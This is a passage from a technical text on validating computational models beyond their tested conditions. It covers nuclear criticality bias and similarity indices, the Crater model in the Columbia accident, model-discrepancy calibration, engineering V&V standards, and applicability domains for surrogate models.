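Here σ is the bias uncertainty, M_A is an administrative margin for unanticipated problems, and M_D is an extra margin for known deficiencies in the set of experiments. If the bias is positive, analysts normally set it to zero.

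One example in the NRC's 2025 guide uses 52 experiments with solutions of highly enriched uranium. When the more precise experiments count for more, the average ratio is 0.99666, so the bias is −0.00334. The bias uncertainty is 0.01141. This is 2.055 times the combined scatter and measurement uncertainty, a factor meant to give 95 percent confidence that 95 percent of similar systems have ratios above 1 + β − σ. The example leaves out the administrative margin, but the NRC's 2001 guide sets a minimum of 0.02. With that margin and no known deficiencies, the limit is

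1 − 0.00334 − 0.01141 − 0.02 = 0.96525.

Most criticality codes simulate random neutron histories, so the calculated k has a statistical uncertainty too. Analysts add two standard deviations to the calculated k before comparing it with the limit. If the standard deviation is 0.001, a calculated k of 0.960 becomes 0.962 and passes, while 0.964 becomes 0.966 and fails.

The bias uncertainty in this example is more than three times the bias, and it depends on how the analyst averages the experiments. If all 52 experiments are weighted equally, the bias shrinks to −0.00221 but its uncertainty grows to 0.01619, and the limit falls to 0.96160, a change larger than the bias. The guide recommends considering both averaging methods, because an experiment's stated uncertainty depends partly on the evaluator's judgement.

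ANSI/ANS-8.24 lets analysts take credit for a positive bias if their benchmarks are closely applicable, but the NRC has generally not accepted this. The worry is that overestimating a positive bias would make the limit too high. The NRC's 2025 guide points out that underestimating a negative bias is just as unsafe, so the benchmarks should be closely applicable in every validation.

### The steps and their usual faults

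The 2025 guide was written to address six faults that reviewers had found in earlier validations. Each fault corresponds to a step in the validation process.

| Step | What the analyst does | Recurring fault |
|---|---|---|
| Characterise the case | Lists the materials, geometry and neutron energies in normal and credible abnormal conditions | |
| Select experiments | Finds benchmarks that match on those features | Inappropriate experiments |
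| Test for trends | Checks whether the bias changes with, for example, neutron energy | Too little trend analysis |
| Calculate the bias and its uncertainty | Chooses a statistical method that suits the data | A method whose prerequisites the data do not meet |
| Define the area of applicability | States the range of conditions that the experiments cover | |
| Identify gaps | Looks for features of the case that no experiment tests | Missed gaps and weaknesses |
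| Set the limit | Combines the bias, its uncertainty and the margins | Bias or uncertainty applied wrongly |
| Document the work | Records the choices so that a reviewer can reproduce them | Inadequate documentation |

Experiments have to match the case because most of the bias in a modern code comes from its nuclear data, especially cross sections. A cross section measures how likely a nucleus is to absorb a neutron, scatter it or split, and it varies with the neutron's energy. A case with different materials or neutron energies relies on different data, which may have different errors. The NRC's 2025 guide therefore requires benchmarks to contain the main fissionable materials, the main neutron absorbers and the moderator, which slows neutrons down. Geometry matters too. For instance, experiments with thick steel around the fuel may not validate a calculation for thin steel panels between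 fuel assemblies.

The 2001 guide gives numerical ranges for how closely an experiment should match the case being analyzed. If the case involves uranium containing 90 percent uranium-235, the uranium in the experiment may contain 80 to 100 percent. For a case at 4 percent, the range is 2.5 to 5.5 percent. The experiment's ratio of moderator atoms to fissile atoms should be within 20 percent of the ratio in the case. These tolerances came from a group of specialists and, according to the NRC, had to be conservative for the group to reach consensus. Analysts may use other values if they can justify them.

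A second example in the NRC's 2025 guide shows why trends matter. It plots the results of 180 uranium-233 experiments against the energy of the average lethargy of neutrons causing fission (EALF), a logarithmic average in electronvolts (eV). The overall bias is only −0.0006, but the trend line gives −0.0083 at 1 eV. An analyst who ignored the trend would subtract 0.031 for bias and uncertainty together at every energy. With the trend, the analyst would subtract 0.024 at 1 eV and about 0.037 at 10 eV. The single figure is therefore larger than necessary at 1 eV and too small to be safe at 10 eV.

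The two examples also need different statistics. Neither set of results follows a normal distribution, but the solution experiments have a long tail only on the high side, so a method that assumes a normal distribution overstates the risk of low results and is therefore cautious. The uranium-233 results have a long tail on the low side, where the same assumption could hide a dangerous error. An analyst who ignored the trend would have to use a rank-based method, which uses the same arithmetic as the 59-run rule for reactor codes.

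A common mistake in applying uncertainty is to use the uncertainty of the average instead of the spread of individual results. The average of 52 independent experiments has about one-seventh the uncertainty of a single experiment, but the case under study is a single system and could fall anywhere in the spread.

The *area of applicability* is the range over which analysts may use the measured bias. It lets someone compare a later case with the existing experiments. As in CSAU, the validation applies to only one version of the code. It also applies only to the nuclear data and computer system used, and the 2025 guide requires analysts to check that the results have not changed, even after an operating-system update.

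If the benchmark experiments lack a material that is in the case, adding a few that contain it does not generally solve the problem. Suppose 57 experiments have an average bias of −0.003, and the analyst adds three with the missing material and a bias of −0.015. The new average is −0.0036, which barely reflects the three relevant results.

The NRC's 2025 guide suggests better remedies. An analyst can leave an unvalidated absorber out of the model if k rises as a result and stays below the limit. The analyst can also estimate the largest plausible error. For panels containing boron-10, a strong absorber, the stated uncertainty in the nuclear data is at most 2 percent. An analyst could change the amount of boron-10 by five times that figure, or 10 percent, calculate the effect on k and subtract it as a margin. The guide describes the factor of five as arbitrary, chosen because it is easy to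 defend.

### Inside the range but unlike the tests

Two common errors in defining the area of applicability are extrapolating too far beyond the experiments and making the area too broad. The NRC's 2025 guide cites earlier advice to extrapolate by less than 10 percent and interpolate over ranges of less than 20 percent, but warns against treating this as purely mathematical. Its uranium-233 example extends the trend line to 50 eV, although the highest-energy experiment is at 10.1 eV. The formula gives a bias of −0.027 at 50 eV, which is correct only if the trend continues beyond the tested range.

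Wide interpolation is the less obvious error. A plant might handle highly enriched uranium both as metal and in solution, and its analysts might want one validation to cover both. Fast neutrons cause most of the fissions in metal, but in an ordinary water solution the neutrons slow down first, so thermal (slow) neutrons cause most of the fissions. The guide compares one experiment of each kind and finds virtually no overlap between the parts of the fission data that affect k.

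Combining the two groups gives a misleading average. The bias is −0.00380 for the solution experiments, +0.00124 for the metal experiments, and −0.00133 for both together. An analyst who used the combined figure for a solution would underestimate the size of the bias by about two thirds.

A trend line, which gives each energy its own bias, does not necessarily solve this. The guide tests one on a solution of highly enriched uranium in heavy water, which contains deuterium instead of ordinary hydrogen and slows neutrons less effectively. The solution's EALF is 13.42 eV, between the values for the ordinary solutions and the metals. The trend line predicts a bias of −0.00216, but the actual bias is −0.01252. The error of about 0.010 would use up half of the minimum administrative margin.

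On a chart of EALF, the heavy-water solution is well inside the tested range, but it is unlike anything tested. It has a different moderator, and its neutrons cause fission at energies that matter little in either group of experiments, so interpolating between the two groups gives almost no information about it. In the 2001 guide, the NRC similarly considers interpolation questionable when experiments span hydrogen-to-fissile atom ratios from 0 to 5,000 but cluster at the two ends.

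### Measuring similarity with c_k

Sensitivity and uncertainty analysis offers another way to judge similarity. A code first calculates how sensitive k is to each item of nuclear data, such as the fission cross section of uranium-235 in one band of energies. The sensitivity is the percentage change in k for a 1 percent change in that item. The index c_k then measures how strongly errors in the shared nuclear data would affect two systems in the same way. It is the correlation between the uncertainties in their k values due to those data:

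c_k = S_a C S_eᵀ / √[(S_a C S_aᵀ)(S_e C S_eᵀ)]

The row S_a contains the sensitivities for the application, which is the case under study, and the row S_e contains those for the experiment. The covariance matrix C contains the variance of each data item and the covariances between items. The symbol ᵀ marks the transpose, which turns a row into a column.

Suppose there are only two data items, with independent errors and standard uncertainties of 1 and 2 percent, so their variances are 1 and 4. The application's sensitivities to them are 0.4 and 0.1, and the experiment's are 0.38 and 0.3.

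- The shared part is 0.4 × 0.38 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.3 × 4 = 0.272.
- The application's variance is 0.4² × 1 + 0.1² × 4 = 0.200.
- The experiment's variance is 0.38² × 1 + 0.3² × 4 = 0.504.
- c_k is 0.272 / √(0.200 × 0.504), or about 0.86.

The two systems are almost equally sensitive to the first item, but their correlation is lower because the experiment is three times as sensitive to the second, which is also less certain.

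Oak Ridge researchers have usually treated experiments with c_k above 0.9 as similar to the application and those between 0.8 and 0.9 as marginally similar. For fuel-processing facilities, the NRC has described values above 0.90 as indicating high similarity and values above 0.95 as indicating very high similarity. An earlier Oak Ridge report for the NRC, *Sensitivity and Uncertainty Analyses Applied to Criticality Safety Validation* (1999), recommended about 20 benchmarks with a c_k of at least 0.8 for an ordinary trend analysis. A companion volume used a least-squares method to estimate how many experiments and how much correlation a validation needs.

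These thresholds are conventions, and the 2025 guide says that analysts should judge acceptable values case by case. If the covariance data were right and the errors normally distributed, one perfectly measured experiment with a c_k of 0.9 would still leave 44 percent of the application's original uncertainty from nuclear data. At 0.8, it would leave 60 percent. A single marginal benchmark is therefore weak evidence, and analysts need several that test different parts of the data.

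In the 1999 report, using c_k also changed the predicted bias for dry uranium oxide with 11 percent uranium-235. By EALF and hydrogen ratio, the oxide resembled both dry systems with about 10 percent uranium-235 and dry systems with 93 percent. The code overpredicted k by about 2 percent for the first group and underpredicted it by about 1 percent for the second, so a traditional trend gave an overprediction of about 0.5 percent for the oxide. By c_k, only the first group was similar, and the estimate rose to between 1 and 2 percent. Across all the systems in the study, the NRC report found that predicted biases sometimes differed between methods by a factor of up to 15.

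### Objections to c_k

The main objection to c_k is that it depends on covariance data, which are less mature than the cross sections and which evaluators produce without a standard method. If a new evaluation reduces the uncertainty of the second item in the two-item example from 2 percent to 1 percent, c_k becomes 0.91. The experiment then moves from marginally similar to similar, although neither system has changed.

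Analysts can repeat the comparison with several covariance libraries. They can also use a different index, E, which compares sensitivities without weighting them by uncertainty, so its value for this pair is 0.91 whatever the uncertainties are. E is more stable, but large sensitivities dominate it even when the underlying data are well known and unlikely to cause much bias. The NRC's 2025 guide also notes that very little advice on using E has been published.

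c_k is also a weak measure of similarity for systems with strong absorbers. A thick boron panel absorbs nearly every slow neutron that reaches it, so a small change in boron's cross section has almost no effect on k. The panel therefore contributes little to c_k, and an experiment without one can look very similar to a storage rack that would be critical without its panels. For these systems, analysts also need the traditional check on materials, and they may still have to show separately that the code handles the absorber correctly.

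Because c_k is a correlation, it also doesn't change when all of an experiment's sensitivities are scaled by the same factor. An experiment with sensitivities of 0.2 and 0.05 would have a c_k of exactly 1 with the application in the example, but any error in the nuclear data would change its k by only half as much as the application's, so its bias would understate the application's bias.

c_k also doesn't show whether the experiments are independent. Researchers often run a series with the same fuel and equipment, so one mistake in the fuel's composition affects every result. ANSI/ANS-8.24 recommends benchmarks from "multiple, independent experimental series". The 52 solution experiments come from seven entries in the international benchmark handbook, with 18 from a single entry. If they contained only as much information as 20 independent experiments, the factor of 2.055 would rise to 2.396,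 and the bias uncertainty would grow from 0.0114 to 0.0133.

The standard statistical methods ignore these correlations, so the calculated uncertainty is too small. Researchers have proposed corrections, but analysts can calculate very different correlations for the same experiments. Until they agree on a method, the most practical protection is to choose experiments from many separate series, even if some have a slightly lower c_k.

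### Spent fuel, where good benchmarks are scarce

Reactor operation uses up fissile uranium and creates plutonium and fission products, some of which absorb neutrons. *Burnup credit* means counting the resulting fall in k when showing that spent fuel is safe to store or transport. An analyst who assumes the fuel is fresh does not have to validate these changes, but may have to put fewer assemblies in a container or space them further apart.

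Ideally, the benchmarks would use real spent fuel of known composition, but there are too few such experiments. The NRC's 2025 guide discusses three substitutes:

- **The French HTC experiments.** In the 1980s, researchers made rods of uranium and plutonium oxides to imitate pressurized-water-reactor fuel after a typical period of use. The 156 configurations match the uranium and plutonium in such fuel very well, but the rods contain no fission products. They are also less similar to fuel that has spent less time in a reactor.
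- **Critical states of commercial reactors.** An operating reactor contains real used fuel and has a k of 1. An analyst's simplified model of it may not, because nobody measures the detailed local temperatures and power. The water is also hotter and less dense than in a storage pool. The NRC has not licensed any burnup-credit analysis that relied mainly on these data.
- **Other experiments with mixed uranium and plutonium oxides.** The handbook contains almost 300, but their plutonium usually matches spent fuel less well.

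The third group shows how much the covariance data can matter. In earlier assessments, a limited number of these experiments had a c_k above 0.8 for spent fuel. With the covariance data released with version 6.2 of SCALE, a widely used set of codes, none reached 0.8 for the pressurized-water-reactor case examined. A later data set made some of them applicable again. An analyst who relied on the threshold alone could have accepted the same experiments, rejected them, and then accepted them again without learning anything new about the fuel.

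No substitute benchmark fully covers the fission products. Analysts can leave them out of the model, which raises the calculated k and avoids the need to validate them. To take credit for their neutron absorption, analysts can instead multiply the sensitivity of k to each fission product's data by the uncertainty in those data to estimate how large a bias the missing experiments might have revealed. That estimate relies on the same covariance data as c_k, and there is no close benchmark to check it against.

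For cases with no benchmark above 0.8, another solution suggested in the 1999 report is to adjust the nuclear data to fit a large set of less similar experiments, then use the adjustments to predict the bias. The 2025 guide rules this out as the main method for now. This method, too, depends on covariance data and on correlations between experiments, and it is unclear how to turn the uncertainty left after the adjustment into a safety limit.

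A burnup-credit calculation needs a second validation because critical experiments, however well chosen, cannot show whether the fuel composition used to calculate k is correct. A separate code predicts that composition from the fuel's history in the reactor, and analysts have to compare its predictions with measurements of spent fuel samples.

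## Using a model beyond the conditions it was tested in

Criticality analysts who can't find a close benchmark can usually leave the fuel where it is while they look for one. Other model users need an answer within days about conditions nobody has tested. In January 2003, engineers in this position used a model called Crater to help judge whether the space shuttle Columbia could return safely.

### Crater and the foam strike on Columbia

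About 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's external fuel tank and hit the left wing. Cameras recorded the strike but not the damage. Boeing analysts estimated the foam's size and speed from the film and entered them into Crater, an equation that predicts how deeply debris penetrates the heat-resistant tiles on the shuttle's underside.

According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), engineers had calibrated the Crater model with projectiles of up to 3 cubic inches. They had not tested larger ones because they didn't believe larger debris could hit the shuttle. The foam that struck *Columbia* measured about 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times the volume of the largest test piece.

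This gap was less obvious in the equation's own variables. The foam was within the limits for speed, density and the ratio of length to diameter, but its diameter was 6 inches and the limit was 2. For pieces of the same shape, density and speed, Crater's predicted depth is proportional to diameter, so tripling the diameter triples the predicted depth. Nobody had checked whether tiles behave that way when hit by such a large piece.

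Crater predicted damage deeper than the tile's thickness, which would have exposed the aluminium airframe to the heat of re-entry. The analysts discounted this result because Crater had overestimated the depth of damage in tests with small projectiles, and because the equation did not account for the tile's denser lower layer, which is much stronger than the outer one.

The analysts were wrong to use Crater far outside its tested range and to assume that it still erred on the safe side there. The assumption was arguably the worse error, because it turned an alarming result into a reassuring one. Crater's tendency to overpredict had been measured with small projectiles, and a bias can change direction with size, as the TRAC reactor code's did for emergency cooling water. The argument about the denser layer had a physical basis, but it needed an estimate of how much that layer would reduce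 the damage from a piece this large.

The analysts also extrapolated for the wing's leading edge, which has panels of reinforced carbon instead of tiles. They used a similar equation, calibrated in 1984 with small ice projectiles. It predicted that an impact at more than 15 degrees would penetrate a panel, and one of the possible foam paths reached the leading edge at 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, the team judged that the panel would survive. Some engineers were uncomfortable with this, but nobody analyzed it further.

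Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February 2003, killing all seven crew members. According to the board's summary, published by Spaceflight Now, the physical cause was a breach in the leading edge of the left wing. The accident therefore isn't evidence of whether Crater's prediction for the tiles was too high or too low.

### Five ways to respond

When the application domain extends past the validation domain, a user can run more tests, restrict how the model is used, add a safety margin, argue from the underlying mechanism that the model still applies, or decline to use the model.

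More tests give the best evidence because they replace an inference with a measurement. Columbia's bolt catchers, for example, were meant to contain fragments of the bolts that release the booster rockets. According to the findings of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, also published by Spaceflight Now, NASA had certified the catchers by extrapolating from an analysis of similar but not identical hardware. When the board had a small sample tested, the catchers fell short of the required safety margin.

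Tests can take months, and measuring the system itself may be quicker. Columbia's engineers asked for photographs of the wing in orbit, which might have made the prediction unnecessary. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that managers declined to request them.

Restricting a model to the conditions it was tested in takes little effort and needs no new evidence. It works best while a design can still change. An engineer sizing a heat exchanger can choose a flow rate within the range of a correlation, but Columbia's analysts had to assess a strike that had already happened, by a piece of foam larger than those their model was tested on.

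A safety margin is reasonable if the user has an independent limit on the error, such as the largest plausible error in a material's nuclear data. A margin based only on the errors seen in tests assumes that errors outside the tested conditions are no larger.

An argument from mechanism may be the only option if nobody can test the model in the new conditions, as with a nuclear waste repository over thousands of years. It still needs evidence that the mechanism works as described in those conditions. In 2003, more detailed impact codes could handle a wider range of sizes and materials than Crater, but NASA and Boeing had not approved them because comparing their results with tests would take too long.

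Refusing to use the model is right when nobody can say how large its error might be. The decision still has to be made, but the people making it will know that they lack a prediction. Without a number from Crater, Columbia's team would have had to report the tile damage as unknown, which would have strengthened the case for photographs.

### The model discrepancy term

Statisticians have tried to estimate a model's error directly and correct for it. The most influential method comes from Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), who write each measurement as

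z = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε.

Here η is the model's output under conditions x with parameters θ, and ε is the measurement error. The term δ is the *model discrepancy*, the difference between the model and reality that remains even when the parameters have their true values.

Kennedy and O'Hagan model the discrepancy as an unknown curve drawn from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over curves in which nearby conditions tend to have similar values. The measurements determine the curve closely at conditions near them, and far away the estimate returns to its assumed average, which is usually zero.

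### The simple machine

Brynjarsdottir and O’Hagan (2014) tested this approach on an imaginary machine that turns effort into work. The equations and results are set out by O’Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*. The model is y = βx, where x is the effort, y is the work and β is the machine's efficiency. The real machine loses some work to friction and other causes, and its output is

y = 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x).

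The true value of β is 0.65, the efficiency at very low effort, where the losses are negligible. With unlimited measurements at efforts between 0.1 and 4, the best-fitting slope is 0.565. The errors follow from the two equations:

| Effort | Real work | Fitted model | Error of fitted model | Error with the true slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.57 | −9% | +5% |
| 2 | 1.18 | 1.13 | −4% | +10% |
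| 4 | 2.17 | 2.26 | +4% | +20% |
| 6 | 3.00 | 3.39 | +13% | +30% |
| 10 | 4.33 | 5.65 | +30% | +50% |

The fitted model is within 0.1 of the real output up to an effort of 4, but at 6 it overestimates the output by 0.39. It underestimates the output at efforts of 1 and 2, so someone who checked only those points would expect the wrong direction of error at 6. Columbia's analysts took the same risk when they used Crater beyond the conditions it was tested in.

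An analyst who ignores the discrepancy becomes more confident in a wrong answer as more data of the same kind are added. In one set of simulated measurements, 11 observations gave a slope of 0.562 with a standard deviation of 0.029, and 91 observations gave a slope of 0.571 with a standard deviation of 0.012. The true value was 3 standard deviations from the first estimate and more than 6 from the second.

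Adding a discrepancy term made predictions accurate at an effort of 1.5, which is inside the range of the data, and more measurements improved them further. At an effort of 6, more measurements didn't help, because they all came from efforts of 4 or less. O'Hagan describes the prediction at 6 as acceptable but says predictions get worse at higher efforts.

This happens because the data cannot separate the parameter from the discrepancy. A slope of 0.65 with one discrepancy curve matches the real machine perfectly at efforts between 0.1 and 4, and so does a slope of 0.5 with a different curve, so no number of measurements below 4 can show which slope is right. Far outside the data, both curves return to zero and the predictions depend only on the slopes. At an effort of 10, the first slope gives 6.5 and the second gives 5.0, while the real output is 4.33.

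Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan then added knowledge about the losses. They required the discrepancy to have zero value and zero slope at zero effort, and to be falling at efforts of 0.5 and 1.5. With realistic assumptions like these, they recovered the true efficiency. But these constraints describe the losses only at low effort, and O'Hagan says that extrapolation also needs good knowledge of the discrepancy outside the data, which he calls "seriously challenging". *Inverse Uncertainty Quantification using the Modular Bayesian Approach based on Gaussian Process* (2018) similarly calls extrapolation beyond the calibrated range questionable, and recommends describing the discrepancy in a way that avoids it.

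### How standards treat extrapolation

Oberkampf and Roy's textbook *Verification and Validation in Scientific Computing* (2010) gives a procedure for quantifying the extra uncertainty. The analyst fits a trend to the errors at the tested conditions, as in Oberkampf's method for interpolation, but then extends it to the intended use. The analyst then takes the upper end of a prediction interval, which widens with distance from the data, and adds that amount to both sides of the predicted range.

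Suppose an analyst applies this to the fitted simple machine, using four exact tests at efforts of 1, 2, 3 and 4, a straight-line trend and a 95 percent interval. At an effort of 6, the allowance is 0.45, which covers the real error of 0.39. At 10, the allowance is 0.79, which is too small to cover the real error of 1.32. The allowance at 6 is sufficient partly by luck, because the interval is wide mainly due to the small number of tests. With many more tests below 4, it would shrink to less than 0.2. The procedure makes the user state an allowance, but that allowance is reliable only if the trend continues.

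The American Society of Mechanical Engineers wrote its standard V&V 40 (2018) for models of medical devices. The user first defines the question and then the model's exact role in answering it, called the *context of use*. The user then rates the *model risk*, which combines how much the decision depends on the model with how much harm a wrong decision could do. Higher model risk calls for stronger evidence.

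V&V 40 assesses *applicability*, the relevance of the measured quantities and test conditions to the context of use, separately from the quality of the validation. For example, a company might test its model of a stent in a straight silicone tube, then use the model to predict metal fatigue in an artery that bends with every step. Even excellent tests in the straight tube could provide little evidence about bending. The company would have to list such differences and explain why each one doesn't matter, or collect more evidence. If it also had years of fatigue tests on the stent itself, the decision would depend less on the model and the gap would matter less.

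NASA wrote the first edition of its *Standard for Models and Simulations* in response to the Columbia accident. Like V&V 40, the current edition considers both the consequences of a decision and how much the model's results influence it. It also requires people who report results to warn decision-makers when a use of the model violates its assumptions or exceeds its limits. Columbia's managers never received a full account of the assumptions and uncertainty in the leading-edge analysis.

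Both standards therefore require more evidence when the stakes are higher. Oberkampf and Roy's procedure gives the same allowance whatever the decision, and the consequences of that decision affect only the choice of tolerance. The two approaches complement each other, because an error estimate is useful in any context but does not determine how much evidence is enough.

### Can a model based on physical laws be extrapolated?

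Some modellers argue that mechanistic models, which are built from physical laws, are safer to extrapolate than fitted formulas. Gravity and the conservation of energy hold far beyond any one set of experiments. On this view, a model with the right laws and parameters should still work in untested conditions.

In *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*, Li and Xiong (2026) present a calibration method that aims to recover a model's true physical parameters, and they say that accurate recovery makes extrapolation reliable. In one simulated example with a true parameter of 2.5 and 61 observations, their method had a typical error of about 0.01, compared with 0.54 for Kennedy and O'Hagan's method. They fitted the model to data between 0 and 1 and predicted from −1 to 2. Its predictions stayed closer to the truth than those of a model fitted to minimize overall error.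 They also report accurate predictions for mirrors used in chip-making at temperatures far above those in the training data.

The opposing view is that a model rarely consists of laws alone. Reactor codes, for instance, combine conservation laws with closure relations that are valid over much narrower ranges. Modellers also leave out effects that are small in the tests but may grow in new conditions.

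*Physical Parameter Calibration* (Li and Xiong, 2022) gives the example of a model without air resistance, used for the first second of a ball's fall. The true gravitational acceleration in the example is 10 metres per second squared, but the value that best fits the ball's position is 7.41, because the lower value partly makes up for the missing drag.

Knowing the true acceleration would not help with a longer fall. Their equations give a fall of 11.4 metres in two seconds for a ball released from high enough, but the model gives 16.8 metres with the fitted acceleration and 22 metres with the true one. The simple machine's true slope also gives larger errors than its fitted slope at 6 and 10. A correct parameter improves extrapolation only if the effects left out of the model stay small or the user corrects for them.

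The omitted part does stay small in the 2026 example. With the right parameter, the model never differs from reality by more than about 1.25, however far the prediction goes. The difference also averages exactly zero over the data, as the method assumes by default. Under the same assumption, the method gives an acceleration of 7.76 for the falling ball. To get 10, the analyst has to supply the ball's average discrepancy, 0.374 metres, which requires already knowing about the drag.

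Rougher knowledge of where a model is reliable can still help. Drag is weakest early in the fall, while the ball is slow. Assuming that the discrepancy averages zero over only the first half second raises the estimate to 8.94. *Bayesian model-data comparison incorporating theoretical uncertainties* (2025) uses the discrepancy term to specify where a theory is more or less reliable, and applies this method to a ball drop and to collisions of heavy atomic nuclei.

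### Evidence that an extrapolation is sound

The dispute is hard to settle in general, but a user can often find out which side is right about a particular model.

One check is to estimate the size of the omitted effect in the intended use. For a fall of 100 metres, the drag-free formula overestimates impact speed by about 29 percent for a baseball and about 8 percent for a bowling ball with a terminal speed of about 80 metres per second. Someone who can accept an error of 10 percent could use the formula for the bowling ball but not for the baseball, although the law of gravity applies equally to both.

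Another useful check is to fit the model separately to different parts of the data. If the model is right, its physical parameters should stay about the same. The simple machine's slope falls from 0.605 for efforts between 0.1 and 2 to 0.529 for efforts between 2 and 6, a sign that the model is missing something. This check needs enough data. In simulations with 91 observations in each range, the slopes were 0.611 and 0.528, a clear difference. With 11 observations, they were 0.549 and 0.533, a difference well within the uncertainty.

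A related check is to set aside the most extreme measurements and predict them from the rest. An analyst who fitted the simple machine on efforts up to 2 would predict an output of 2.42 at an effort of 4, which is 12 percent above the real output of 2.17. That error would be a good reason not to trust the model at an effort of 8. A successful prediction at twice the tested range is also weak support for one at ten times the range.

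O'Hagan's second example shows that a model fitted to a short record can predict badly beyond it. An object heats up in a hot medium, then cools as the medium cools. The model assumes exponential cooling, but the real cooling follows a different curve. Fitted to measurements up to time 1, the model predicts a peak temperature of 19.4 at time 5, but the real peak is 12.2 at time 2.2. The early data come almost entirely from the heating phase, so they contain little information about the cooling that determines the peak.

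When a model has fitted components, the most useful evidence often comes from testing each component separately under the new conditions. For example, when nobody can test a whole reactor plant, engineers can test one part of it at full size. It also helps to check whether the dimensionless groups that govern the behaviour stay within their tested ranges. If they do, a larger size or higher speed may not be an extrapolation in the respects that matter, although scaling distortions can remain.

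Checks on existing data cannot reveal an effect that begins only outside the range of those data. A panel may survive every small impact undamaged and then break under a larger one, with no trend in the earlier results to predict it. If such a threshold is plausible and the consequences are serious, the user needs either a test under the intended conditions or a design that keeps the system within the tested range.

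## Valid ranges of surrogate models learned from simulations

A detailed simulation can take hours or days to run, so engineers often replace it with a surrogate model, or emulator, a fast approximation fitted to the outputs of a limited number of runs. The response surfaces in the CSAU reactor study were surrogates. Many newer surrogates are neural networks, and some take millions of numbers as input.

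A surrogate can mispredict the real system because it fails to reproduce the simulation, or because it reproduces a simulation that is wrong. Its publisher therefore has to state where the surrogate matches the simulation and, separately, where the simulation matches the real system.

### Two boundaries and one tolerance

Suppose the simulation calculates a dropped baseball's fall time with the drag-free formula, and the surrogate is a straight line through the formula's times for drops of 20 and 60 metres.

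| Height | Surrogate | Simulation | Real baseball |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 metres | 2.76 seconds | 2.86 seconds | 2.96 seconds |
| 60 metres | 3.50 seconds | 3.50 seconds | 3.69 seconds |
| 100 metres | 4.98 seconds | 4.52 seconds | 4.94 seconds |

At 40 metres, the surrogate predicts 0.1 seconds less than the simulation, and the simulation predicts 0.1 seconds less than the real time, so the total error is 0.2 seconds. At 100 metres, the two errors are much larger but nearly cancel. Someone who compared the surrogate only with real drops from that height would wrongly conclude that it was reliable there.

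A publisher should assume that the surrogate's error and the simulation's error add, since they may not cancel. For a total tolerance of 0.3 seconds, the publisher might allow 0.1 for the surrogate and 0.2 for the simulation. The surrogate's error stays within its limit from about 15 to 71 metres, and the simulation's does so up to about 60 metres. The publisher can therefore claim the 0.3-second tolerance for real baseballs only from about 15 to 60 metres.

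AI weather models have the same two boundaries. Most of them learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines a physics-based model with observations. ERA5 underestimates the maximum winds of tropical cyclones (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026, *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*), so an AI model that matched it perfectly would underestimate them too.

### Seven ways to draw the surrogate's boundary

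| Method | Accepts a new input if | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box of training ranges | Every variable is within its range in the training runs | Almost none | Most of the box can be far from any run |
| Convex hull | The input is a weighted average of training inputs, with no negative weights | One optimisation problem per input | Ignores gaps inside, and excludes nearly everything when there are many variables |
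| Distance or density | Enough training inputs are nearby | A search of the training data, or a separate density model | Depends on how the user scales and weights the variables |
| Leverage | The input is close to the centre of the training inputs, relative to their spread | One matrix calculation | Ignores gaps near the centre |
| Gaussian-process variance | The surrogate's own variance is small | Grows with the cube of the number of runs | Depends on the assumed smoothness |
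| Ensemble disagreement | Several separately trained surrogates agree | Several rounds of training | All of them can make the same error |
| Conformal prediction | The calculated error band is narrower than the tolerance | Extra runs for calibration | Loses its guarantee when conditions change |

A box is misleading when there are many inputs, because most of its volume is then in the corners. A circle that touches all four sides of a square fills 79 percent of it, but a ball that touches every side of a ten-dimensional cube fills only about 0.25 percent. If the training runs fill that ball, the box contains about 400 times the volume they cover. A box is more reliable for rejecting inputs than for accepting them, because any input outside the box is also outside the convex hull.

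Chemists often use leverage for models that predict a substance's properties from its structure. The OECD's principles for validating these models call for a defined domain of applicability. The leverage of a new substance is

h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x,

where x lists its variables, with a 1 added for the constant term, and X contains the same list for each training substance. The usual warning limit is 3(p + 1)/n for p variables and n training substances, which is three times the average leverage. With 5 variables and 90 substances, the limit is 0.2.

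Suppose a model has one variable, with five training points at 0 and five at 10. The leverage limit is 0.6, and each training point has a leverage of 0.2. An input at 5, in the middle of the gap, has a leverage of 0.1, the lowest possible value. The heavy-water uranium solution was in a gap like this, between two groups of criticality experiments.

A distance measure can detect such gaps. *Predicting into unknown space?* (Meyer and Pebesma, 2020) presents one for models that predict maps from variables such as climate and elevation. This dissimilarity index is the distance from a new point to its nearest training point, divided by the average distance between training points. *waywiser* (2023), a paper on software that calculates the index, gives its upper limit as the 75th percentile of the index in the training data plus 1.5 times the interquartile range. If the first and third quartiles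 are 0.1 and 0.2, the limit is 0.35.

Map modellers call the accepted region the area of applicability, as criticality analysts do. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) describes it as the area where the model's cross-validation performance is assumed to hold. Cross-validation means repeatedly leaving out some data, training on the rest and predicting what was left out. The area's limit therefore doesn't depend on how much error the user can tolerate, and a point can be inside it even if the typical error there is unacceptable.

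The result also depends on how the modeller divides the data. One of Meyer and Pebesma's examples has 500 training points clustered around 50 locations. If the modeller leaves out points at random, most of them still have close neighbours in the training set, so the measured error is a poor guide to the error between the clusters. Leaving out whole clusters gives a more realistic estimate.

A Gaussian-process surrogate gives each prediction a variance that grows with distance from the training runs. For a single run and a common choice of correlation, the variance at distance d is a fraction 1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²) of its maximum, where ℓ is the assumed distance over which outputs stay similar. At a distance of 1, the fraction is 63 percent if ℓ is 1, but only 11 percent if ℓ is 3. Once the modeller has chosen ℓ and the maximum, the variance depends only on where the runs are, so it does not measure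 the surrogate's actual error.

Conformal prediction uses measured errors instead. The modeller might keep 99 simulation runs out of training and rank the surrogate's errors on them. The 90th smallest error becomes the half-width of a band around each new prediction. The band has at least a 90 percent chance of containing the simulation's output, whatever kind of surrogate the modeller uses. This guarantee requires the 99 runs and the new case to be *exchangeable*, which means every ordering of the 100 cases is equally likely. Random draws from the same conditions are exchangeable, but the guarantee does not cover a new case from a hotter range than the 99 runs.

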